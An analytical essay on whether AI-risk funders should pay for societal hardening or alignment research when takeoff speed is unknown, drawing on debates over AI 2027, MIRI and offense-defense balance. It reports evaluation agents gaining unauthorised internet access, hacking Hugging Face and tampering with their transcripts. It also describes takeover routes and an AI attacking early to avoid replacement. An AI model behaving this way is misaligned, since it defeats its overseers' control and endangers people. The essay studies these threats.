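# Societal hardening or alignment research: where the next dollar does more when takeoff speed is unknown

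## What are funders choosing between?

Governments, companies and charitable foundations spend money to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to a catastrophe. Some of this money goes to societal hardening, meaning measures outside the AI system that make attacks on society less likely to succeed or less damaging. Some goes to alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and checking whether they do. The best way to divide a budget between the two depends on several things. The hardest to plan around is how fast AI will improve once AI systems do most of the research that improves them, because nobody knows how fast that will be.

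Suppose a foundation has 100 million dollars to spend on reducing risks from AI. One applicant wants to test wastewater at airports and hospitals for the genetic material of unfamiliar pathogens, so that health authorities learn of an engineered outbreak sooner. Another wants to hire researchers and rent computing power to find out whether an AI system that behaves well in tests also behaves well when nobody is checking. Either applicant could use the full sum. The foundation has to decide which would do more with the money, or how to split it between them.

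### What belongs under each heading

Cyber hardening already attracts large commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI promised US$1 billion in subsidised access to its own security tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The first recipients include American water utilities, grid operators, local governments and community banks.

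Biological hardening covers pathogen detection, the screening of orders for dangerous genetic material, and non-drug measures such as masks and air cleaning. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers developers of such defences sponsored access to an AI model, GPT-Rosalind. Infrastructure hardening relies on older methods, such as spare transformers, water pumps that staff can run by hand, and repair plans that crews have rehearsed. These limit the damage from a failure, whatever its cause. "Resilience" is a broader term that also includes recovery.

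Some alignment researchers look for training methods that keep a system pursuing its intended goal even on tasks too difficult for a human to grade. Others test whether a model has picked up goals that its developers did not intend, by examining its internal workings or putting it in situations where it could gain by misbehaving.

Some projects could be classed as either hardening or alignment research. A workable rule is to classify them by what the money changes. A project counts as alignment research if it changes the AI system or what people know about the system's behaviour, and as hardening if it changes something else that an attacker has to get past. Laboratory security, which stops thieves from copying a model, is therefore hardening, although it happens inside an AI company.

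The same goes for requiring risky evaluations to run on networks with no outside connection, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers to consider in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (The paper has more than twenty authors, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer.) Independent model testing counts as alignment research because it produces knowledge about the system. It fits the category imperfectly, since a tester who measures only whether a model could design a virus learns nothing about the model's goals.

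Laboratory security also differs from the rest of hardening in that it works at the source, before anyone has attacked anything. Conclusions about pathogen detection or backup power therefore do not automatically apply to it.

Funders define these categories differently. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* groups biological defence, cyber defence and model safety under one heading in the OpenAI Foundation's programme. Work on new laws or a campaign to pause AI development is neither societal hardening nor alignment research, but a foundation may well want to pay for that too.

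### Two threats, and when each kind of spending acts

In a misaligned takeover, an AI system with goals its developers did not intend gains lasting control against human wishes. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. For example, a terrorist group might use it to design a virus, or officials who control a powerful system might use it to seize a government. The two can look alike from the outside, but they differ in whose goal the harm serves.

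In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of cyber evaluations to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with their own activity transcripts. This was not misuse, because no person wanted the attack, and it was not a takeover, because the agents gained no lasting control. Better alignment might have kept the agents from trying, and better security at OpenAI or Hugging Face might have stopped them if they did.

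Alignment research gives only partial protection against misuse. A model that does what its developer intends will refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen if the developer wants it to refuse. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that small teams with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can remove such safeguards cheaply. And if the developer misuses the system, alignment makes it a more dependable tool for doing so.

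The table below sorts spending by threat and by the stage at which it acts, with stages similar to those in the causal chain that Bernardi and colleagues use.

| Stage | Misaligned takeover | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before a dangerous system exists | Alignment research: training methods, tests for unintended goals | Alignment research: models that reliably refuse harmful requests. Hardening: laboratory security |
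| A dangerous system exists, but no attack has begun | Alignment research: checks on systems in use. Hardening: isolated test networks, patched software | Hardening: laboratory security, patched software, screening of genetic orders |
| During an attack | Hardening: cutting the system off from networks and machines | Hardening: pathogen detection, protective equipment, backup power |
| After an attack | Hardening: repairs, if the attempt failed | Hardening: vaccines, repairs, restored services |

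Alignment research falls in the upper half of the table. Hardening extends further down and can help most in the misuse column. The bottom of the takeover column is nearly empty by definition, because people can no longer organise a recovery if the system has gained lasting control.

Funders have to pay for a measure before the stage at which it acts. A pathogen detector acts during an attack, but engineers must build it and laboratories must learn to use it well before then. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Whether those years are available depends on takeoff speed.

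### How fast is fast?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, which is too short to build most physical defences in response. A slow takeoff lasts several years, during which people widely use AI systems that are strong but not overwhelming.

Older writing on takeoff uses the same words with different meanings. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, set much of the vocabulary. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists his durations as minutes, hours or days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. People now mostly use "slow" for what Bostrom called moderate. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson that commentators had treated as a slow takeoff.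 In it, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. That is fast for someone who has to build vaccine factories.

A feedback loop drives a takeoff. AI systems that can do AI research enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it again. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists summarise the balance between these effects in a number called the returns to research effort, written *r*. When *r* is above 1, the growth in the workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty, and progress accelerates. When *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and when it is below 1, progress slows.

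Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of past progress in three branches of AI research, with best guesses for *r* ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments, or the months that a large training run takes, could slow this acceleration.

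A tenfold rise over eighteen months also falls between the fast and slow cases as defined above, so a foundation that considers only those two will miss it. Utilities could probably patch a good deal of software in that time, but it is doubtful that anyone could plan, build and staff a new vaccine plant.

People also disagree about what makes a takeoff slow. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a fast view, in which software improvements alone produce vastly superhuman AI within months. On the slow view, the feedback loop starts only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making the hardware, so the process takes years. She suspects that many sceptics about AI risk expect neither kind of takeoff.

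Evidence from late 2026 has not settled how fast takeoff will be. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the headline estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI. Partly on that basis, the update forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check most of the support for the estimate.

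OpenAI's figures suggest slower progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a metric similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predict.

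These measurements bear mainly on when a takeoff might begin, and none of them measures its speed. A takeoff could begin soon and last years, or begin late and finish in weeks. The foundation needs to know both the start date and the duration, because its time for building defences is the wait before takeoff plus the length of the takeoff. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs the crucial events to come after 2027, or if it would fail in that case.

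### The value of the next dollar

A foundation needs to know the marginal value of each kind of spending, which is the reduction in expected harm from the next unit of money. It could choose wrongly if it asks instead which threat is worse or which field has achieved more. Average value, the total reduction divided by all the money spent, is usually higher than marginal value because sensible funders pay for the best projects first, so later money buys less.

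Suppose, using invented figures, that other funders have already put $150 million into alignment research. The first $50 million cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and each further $50 million cuts it by half as much as the one before, so the next would cut it by 0.25 points. Nobody has yet funded hardening, where the first $50 million would cut the chance by 0.4 points, with the same halving after that. The next $50 million would therefore reduce the risk more if spent on hardening, even though alignment research has the larger effect at equal levels of funding.

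A cause can remove more risk in total and still be the worse use of the next dollar. On these figures, alignment research has already removed 3.5 points of risk, an average of nearly 1.2 for each 50 million, while hardening could never remove more than 0.8 at any level of spending. Yet the foundation's first 50 million does more in hardening (0.4 points against 0.25). Its second 50 million does more in alignment research (0.25 against 0.2), so an even split removes 0.65 points, compared with 0.6 if everything goes to hardening and 0.375 if everything goes to alignment research.

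The example makes two assumptions that a real foundation could not. It treats every catastrophe as equally bad, when most people would consider a permanent loss of human control worse than a pandemic that society survives. It also assumes that spending on one side does not affect the value of spending on the other.

### The claim at issue

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the view, common among people who expect AI far smarter than humans, that the outcome is all or nothing and depends on alignment. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, and aligned AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. The foundation should therefore give the waste-water project nothing. The paper argues against this view, partly because some dangers, including new weapons, may arrive before any aligned superintelligence can help.

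On a more moderate view, the answer depends on speed. Hardening is worthless in the fastest scenarios, because an AI system that went from human level to far beyond it in weeks would find a way around any defence people had prepared. It is valuable in slower scenarios, where attackers are strong but beatable and defenders have time to respond, and against misuse, which can happen before any takeoff. In August 2026, The Straits Times reported that OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies had warned that time to strengthen cyber defences was running short.

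This is the claim to test, and the part about slower scenarios and misuse looks easier to defend, though the answer may vary by field. Chan and colleagues expect that cyber attack and cyber defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus copies and spreads itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

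The argument about the fastest scenarios depends on defences being worthless, which is a stronger claim than that they are unlikely to work. A defence that delayed a rapidly improving system by one week would have some value if people could use that week to shut the system down.

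## Is hardening worthless if an AI improves itself very fast?

Suppose AI goes from human-level research ability to far beyond it in two months, and the resulting system has goals its developers did not intend. The argument that hardening could not have helped goes like this:

1. Defences take longer to build than the takeoff lasts.
2. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, needs only one open route to take control.
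3. It will find routes that nobody foresaw.
4. So hardening does not change the outcome.

The argument is about misaligned takeover, not misuse. Only its claim about the time to build defenses requires a fast takeoff. If a superintelligence needs just one route to takeover and can always find a new one, hardening would fail even if the takeoff lasted twenty years.

### The case against hardening the world

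The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that even a massive hardening effort "probably wouldn't help much" against a hostile AI smarter than humans. The argument appears in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book includes a story in which an AI, Sable, causes a catastrophe, and in the supplement MIRI considers whether a later start would give humanity time to prepare.

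Governments could, for example, require every laboratory that makes custom DNA to check that it is not producing anything known to be dangerous. But if only American laboratories had to comply, an AI could offer a high price to a laboratory in another country. A list of forbidden viruses would also miss anything new, and a smart enough AI might fool a more sophisticated check.

MIRI is also pessimistic about computer security. Regulators have struggled to close holes in the US telephone network that let foreign spies listen to American officials' calls. Simple AI tools could fix many superficial flaws, but MIRI expects that an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself.

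These examples rest on a general claim that a superintelligence can do harm through any channel it can use to do good. If people locked down the laboratories and the networks, it could start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. MIRI thinks it most likely that the AI would use a channel people cannot anticipate today. Realistically, people would therefore have to stop a rogue superintelligence before anyone creates it.

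This claim is weaker than saying that hardening is worthless. MIRI accepts that such measures could make the world a little more secure, but objects that this would take a herculean effort. A foundation with $100 million would fund only part of that effort, so it needs to know how much of the gain its money would buy and what the same money would do in alignment research.

MIRI's argument also leaves out laboratory security, which can help before a superintelligence exists, when MIRI thinks people can still act.

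### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In its darker ending, political and corporate leaders come to trust misaligned AI systems. In mid-2030 the AI in control, Consensus-1, secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

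In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts for the sake of argument that AI could become this capable but disputes that it would then win so easily. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

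He considers biological attack, hacking and persuasion, and calls doom by each "far from a slam-dunk". For biology, he roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut spread by a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles.

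The upper end of that range might be enough. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so an eighteenfold cut in transmission would just about halt its spread, but a tenfold cut would not. The estimates also apply to diseases that already exist, whereas Consensus-1 could design a new one to get around the installed defences.

Vitalik expects defenders to beat hackers in the end, because developers with very capable bug-finding AI will fix their software before they release it. He admits that an attacker who alone had such a tool would find plenty of flaws in the short term. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI advisers that point out manipulation. If time is short, he would give them first to politicians, officials and others who make the important decisions.

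Vitalik acknowledges that his argument holds only if Consensus-1 does not control every police force and army, cannot disable all countries' defences at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody bothers to build defences. He also concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody keeps up. A fast takeoff could easily produce that situation, so his reply supports hardening least under a fast takeoff, where its value is most in doubt.

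Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could stop any particular attack if a rival company with an aligned AI did the preparing. But he doubts such a rival would exist. By then companies may have merged, and an aligned AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months.

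He also thinks surviving the first strike would not be enough. Even if France's power grid could resist hacking by a superintelligence, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from factories in America and China.

In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to Vitalik's method. He argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better attack than any plan humans can think of, so finding weaknesses in particular plans does not make people much safer. Misaligned systems might also be building the defences.

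Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had not yet read Vitalik's essay but challenged the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. He added that societies often fail to act even after a disaster, since governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous after Covid-19.

Tom Davidson, who forecasts AI takeoff, was less worried about a rival that lagged behind. He wrote that a six-month delay seems fine if both a takeover and the defences against it need years of physical building.

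### How much time defenders have

Even if takeoff lasts only two months, a foundation also has the time before it begins and whatever time the AI needs afterwards to acquire weapons, factories or political allies. In the AI 2027 scenario, about three years pass between the arrival of superhuman AI and the attack.

The claim about building time therefore fails for any defence that people finish before takeoff, and a long building time is a reason to start early. A stockpile of protective masks is available from the first day of takeoff, whether takeoff is fast or slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends such stockpiles, along with germ-killing lamps and systems for tracking new pathogens, and urges people to deploy protective technologies as soon as possible. The paper adds that even superintelligence may not do much to speed up the negotiation of new institutions and treaties.

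How much hardening people can finish depends mostly on when the takeoff begins. If it begins in 2027, a foundation that spends its money in late 2026 might fill the warehouse, but it could not refit the ventilation in most of the world's buildings. If it begins in 2035, the foundation could do far more, even if the takeoff then lasts only a few weeks. Kokotajlo and Buterin agree that later dates leave more room for defence.

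Yudkowsky's examples are evidence about what societies do when left to themselves. They may even give a funder a reason to support hardening. If nobody else is building a useful defence, the best opportunities are still available, and the defence will exist only if the foundation pays for it. But the examples count against hardening if what's missing is something money cannot easily buy, such as a government's willingness to install what a foundation has developed.

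Davidson's point about the six-month lag depends on what slows the attacker down. If AI research were running at ten times its old pace, an AI six months behind would be missing the equivalent of five years of progress. That gap could decide a contest between hackers. But even with five years' worth of better designs, an AI would need time to build the factories and machines it needed, and other people could build during that time too.

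Defenders would need a reason to act, though. In AI 2027, governments help Consensus-1 build because they believe it is on their side. Defenders in that story have three years but do not know they need them. Davidson's argument works best if an aligned rival exists and someone in power already suspects the leading AI.

A close race between companies might not help either. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, worries that several misaligned superintelligences would overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by making a deal with humans and exposing the others. Finnveden favours trying such deals, but does not think they would reliably prevent a takeover.

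### One open route can have many steps

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) also includes the idea that one gap is enough. Its "single domain theorem" states that if attackers beat defenders in even one field, and winning in that field is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. Despite the name, the paper does not prove this. The claim depends mostly on the condition that winning in one field is sufficient for takeover, and the paper's own example shows how much has to go right for attackers before that condition is met.

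In the example, an AI escapes its training environment. It then persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again unless people obey. This is one route, and defenders can stop an attempt that follows it by blocking any one of the steps.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a takeover takes five steps and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If hardening lowers the chance at each step to 80 per cent, the total falls to about 33 per cent, so a modest improvement at each step reduces the overall risk by 26 percentage points.

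But an AI may not have to stop at one attempt. If *p* is the chance of completing a step, *n* the number of steps and *m* the number of independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ.

If the AI in the example gets ten attempts, it succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time without hardening and about 98 per cent of the time with it. The same defences now reduce the risk by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 26 before.

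So the claim about a single open route is too strong if the AI gets one or two chances, and close to correct if it gets many. A failed attempt could alert people, who might then shut the system down before it tried again. An AI that expected this could try everything at once, so that nobody could learn from the first failure in time. Viliam, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, imagines it releasing a virus, poisoning the water supply and sending out drones on the same day.

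Some routes are also short because humans have already built the weapons. An AI that gained control of existing nuclear weapons, or tricked their owners into using them, would not need years to build an army. Seth Herd, commenting on the essay by otto.barten and Martin, considers these weapons the biggest risk and points to Steven Byrnes's essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* for a careful treatment of how to defend them.

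Defenders have another handicap, which otto.barten and Martin discuss. An AI that follows its owners' wishes has to obey the law, so it may have no authority to act on other people's computers or in other countries. A hostile AI can break into data centres, steal money and use it to hire people. Defenders also have some advantages, such as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, and otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

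### Routes nobody foresaw

Demski's objection is harder to test. Vitalik can show that air filters would weaken one kind of attack and better software another, but no list of defences, however long, can rule out an attack it doesn't cover.

A thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives some support to the view that hardening is worthless if an AI improves itself very fast. In it, a century of intellectual progress happens between 1925 and 1935. Some preparation would have been possible, but even someone trying hard to predict the major developments would have missed many of them. For example, a planner in 1925 could hardly have prepared to protect a country's computers, because electronic computers had not been invented.

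Some defences, however, don't need a correct forecast. Food stocks and backup power would have helped keep people alive in the imagined 1930s whatever had caused the emergency. A foundation that takes unforeseen attacks seriously therefore has reason to prefer such general measures to a defence against one particular weapon, but it should not expect them to stop an AI from taking control.

The existence of some unforeseen routes also doesn't mean the AI will always find one that works. It could not use a route that needed more energy, equipment or time than it could get without anyone noticing. How often that would hold it back is unknown, and people's guesses seem to depend on how far above human ability they expect AI to go. Gavin Runeblade, another commenter in the exchange, suspects that arguments about methods of attack are really about how much smarter than humans a superintelligence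 would be, which evidence about air filters will not settle.

### A weaker AI might try first

An AI has to pass through lower levels of ability before it becomes a superintelligence. The argument that hardening is worthless leaves out this period, because it assumes that the attacker is already a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's model, in which a system passes human level, then starts to contribute most of its own improvement, then matches the whole of human civilisation, and only later reaches what he calls strong superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, an AI would still go through these stages, perhaps within weeks.

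An AI might attack during those weeks. otto.barten and Martin suggest that an AI that expected its developers to shut it down might prefer a poor chance of success to none. It might also overestimate its own abilities, or want something much smaller than control of the world. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model whose developer will replace it within months cannot wait until victory is certain.

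In a fast takeoff, developers would replace models even sooner, which could put more pressure on a model to act early unless it expected its successor to share its goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent.

Hardening could plausibly stop this kind of attacker, though not every time. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities would already be dangerous, because they could come to outnumber humans, control more resources, and have the advantage if they worked together.

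Herd thinks defences like those Vitalik proposes would work against AI at around human level but not against a true superintelligence, and calls them a stopgap that would improve safety for months to years. A fast takeoff would shorten that period because AI would spend less time at the levels where the defences work.

Vitalik suggests that a high chance of even partial failure could deter a more patient AI, one that already held a powerful position, from attacking at all. But if the AI loses little by waiting, it may wait until it is stronger. Deterrence would then give people more time, which helps only if they use it to find out that the AI is misaligned and do something about it.

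### Small value is not zero value

Suppose that, in a fast takeoff, the foundation's $100 million spent on hardening would lower the chance of a takeover from 50 per cent to 49.99 per cent, and that a takeover would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction of 0.01 percentage points would prevent 800,000 deaths in expectation, at a cost of $125 each. Even if the foundation thought a fast takeoff had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the cost would be $1,250 per death prevented, before counting any benefits of hardening in other scenarios. Hardening could therefore be a very good use of money even if its effect on the odds in a fast takeoff were too small to notice.

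Hardening could still be the wrong use of the money. If the same $100 million spent on alignment research lowered the chance of takeover by five in ten thousand, alignment research would prevent five times as many deaths. But once other funders had paid for the best alignment projects, hardening could become the better choice, even for someone who cared only about fast takeoffs. That could not happen if hardening had no value in a fast takeoff.

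The calculation is weak because nobody can measure a change of one in ten thousand in the chance of an event that has never happened. An applicant could write down almost any small number and multiply it by 8 billion. The foundation should therefore ask which step of an attack the project would block, how strong an AI it could hold off, or how long it would delay one and what people would do with the delay. An applicant who cannot answer has given no reason to estimate one in ten thousand rather than one in ten billion.

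### What would make the value exactly zero

For hardening to have no value at all in a fast takeoff, the outcome would have to be the same with and without it in every version of a fast takeoff that the funder considers possible. At least these things would have to be true:

- No AI weak enough for the defences to stop ever attempts a takeover.
- Closing one route never lowers the AI's chance of success, because it always has another that is just as good.
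- Defences never delay an attack or expose it early, or people can do nothing useful with the warning.
- Defences never affect the AI's decision about whether to attack.
- The harm is equally bad either way, so that no defence ever leaves more people alive or in a better position.

Some of these claims could well hold in the most extreme case. If a system went from human level to strong superintelligence in an afternoon, without anyone noticing, there might be no weaker attacker to stop and no time to respond to a warning. The claims are much harder to believe for a four-month takeoff, which also counts as fast. In that case, even a week's delay could help developers discover what the AI was doing.

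The funder would also have to be certain of all five. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that hardening would fail completely, but thinks it would otherwise cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point, should expect an average reduction of one in ten thousand, the figure used in the calculation above.

Hardening could also do enough harm to cancel such a small benefit. MIRI warns against confusing the enormous effort that might add a little security with the far smaller efforts now under way. If those smaller efforts persuaded a government that AI development could safely continue, they could raise the chance of takeover by more than the defences lowered it.

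## What does hardening achieve against misuse and in a slower takeoff?

Hardening should have real value against misuse and in a slower takeoff. A person who misuses AI is a much weaker opponent than a superintelligence. A terrorist group with a capable model can still run out of money, make mistakes or get caught, and so can an AI system that is strong but not overwhelming. Stopping one attack is worth something even if the next one succeeds, because people can recover from most attacks. It is less clear how much of this value a foundation can buy, and most of the evidence comes from computer security.

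### Living with capabilities that already exist

Bernardi and colleagues divide the available measures into two groups. The first changes what AI can do or who has it, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it to a few trusted customers first. The second, which they call adaptation, changes the rest of society so that AI capabilities do less harm, taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and building sea walls. Adaptation covers roughly the same ground as societal hardening, although laboratory security falls in the first group because it limits who gets a model.

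Adaptation can work at three points. One of the threats they discuss is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a city's power grid:

- Avoidance lowers the chance that the group makes the attempt. Governments can agree to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, or get better at spotting intruders who are still preparing.
- Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Grid operators can use AI to find and patch flaws in their software, and can warn each other about attacks.
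- Remedy limits the damage once an attack has succeeded. Hospitals can keep backup power, and engineers can rehearse restarting the grid.

The threat of prosecution may achieve little in this example, since terrorists tend to fear retaliation less than governments do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that such attacks would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, and that avoidance, defence and remedy would each cut deaths by a quarter. Together they would reduce deaths to about 420 a year. Remedy alone would save 250 people a year, but added to the other two it would save only about 140 more, because there would be fewer successful attacks to recover from. A funder who added up the benefits that three applicants claimed separately would expect to save 750 people a year, when the three together would save about 580.

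Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about the merits of particular measures. A foundation can use it to notice that it has funded only software patches, but not to determine whether backup power would be a better use of its money.

### Why adaptation matters more as AI gets cheaper

In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. GPT-3 isn't dangerous, but a dangerous capability would probably get cheaper in much the same way.

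Restricting access becomes harder with every new developer. If each developer independently has a 98 per cent chance of keeping a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, the chance that all succeed is 94 per cent with three developers and 56 per cent with 29. A single failure may be enough for the capability to spread, because people can copy a leaked model. Hardening measures such as backup power at a hospital work equally well whichever developer failed.

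Restrictions also affect people with good reasons for access. A model without virology knowledge can't help a terrorist with virology, but it can't help a student or a vaccine researcher with it either.

The argument is weaker for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to build. Restrictions on those models can still give defenders time. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. AISI's later tests found a narrower gap, but they don't show whether open-weight models will match the jumps that the leading models made in spring 2026. If the gap stays under a year, defenders who see a new attack capability in a leading model have some months to prepare before it becomes widely available.

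### Resilience or restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, want governments to put resilience ahead of restricting access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have been enormously costly, but they could at least target enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict downloadable models, then paid access to other companies' models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Even then, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo the effect of these restrictions.

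Advocates of hardening cite computer security as their main precedent. When worms spread across the internet, people built better browsers and operating systems, paid for reports of flaws, and patched software faster, without restricting who could buy a computer. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

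This is decent evidence that society can absorb powerful attack tools, but the transition was painful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The precedent is less reassuring in biology, because a society can survive a few bad years of website failures but might not recover from an engineered pandemic.

The main objection is that defenders adopt new tools late. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the labour market slowly because organisations need time to build products, satisfy regulators and change how staff work. They concede that an attacker can skip these steps, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now. The slow adoption that reassures them about jobs therefore weakens their case on security.

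A small calculation gives a sense of how much lateness costs. If a hospital takes *t* days to patch a flaw, and attackers arrive at random once every *T* days on average, the chance that they arrive before the patch is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

If a hospital takes 30 days to patch a flaw and an attacker comes along every 60 days on average, the chance of an attack before the patch is 39 per cent. If AI makes attackers ten times faster and the hospital still takes 30 days, the chance rises to over 99 per cent. Patching within a week would lower that to 69 per cent, and patching within a day would lower it to 15 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general a defender who speeds up only a little remains badly exposed to fast attackers.

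The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, had already criticised the idea of slow adoption in an exchange about an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. One example is a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval.

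Defenders might move that fast too, but the example gives little reason to expect it. A doctor can consult a chatbot alone, while repairing a hospital's network takes an IT department with a budget and permission to switch systems off. The group's deeper disagreement is about takeoff. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to invalidate any estimate of what attackers cannot do. If that is right, the case for resilience holds until AI starts improving itself, but perhaps not for long afterward.

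Late adoption may be a reason for a funder to spend. A large software company will probably buy good security for itself, but a rural hospital may not have it for years unless somebody else pays. Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the US government's difficulty in passing laws, allocating money and getting its agencies to cooperate, which a private grant will not do much to fix.

### What a slower takeoff gives defenders

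In a slow takeoff, attackers spend years at levels of ability where ordinary defences can still stop them. The best measurements of one such level come from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

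The best results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10.

The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Each test began with the attacker already inside the network. The results therefore show that these models could take over a small, weakly defended network, but not how they would do against a good defence. A funder would most like to know how much a good defence would reduce the models' success rate. AISI had not yet measured this, but it planned to build defended ranges.

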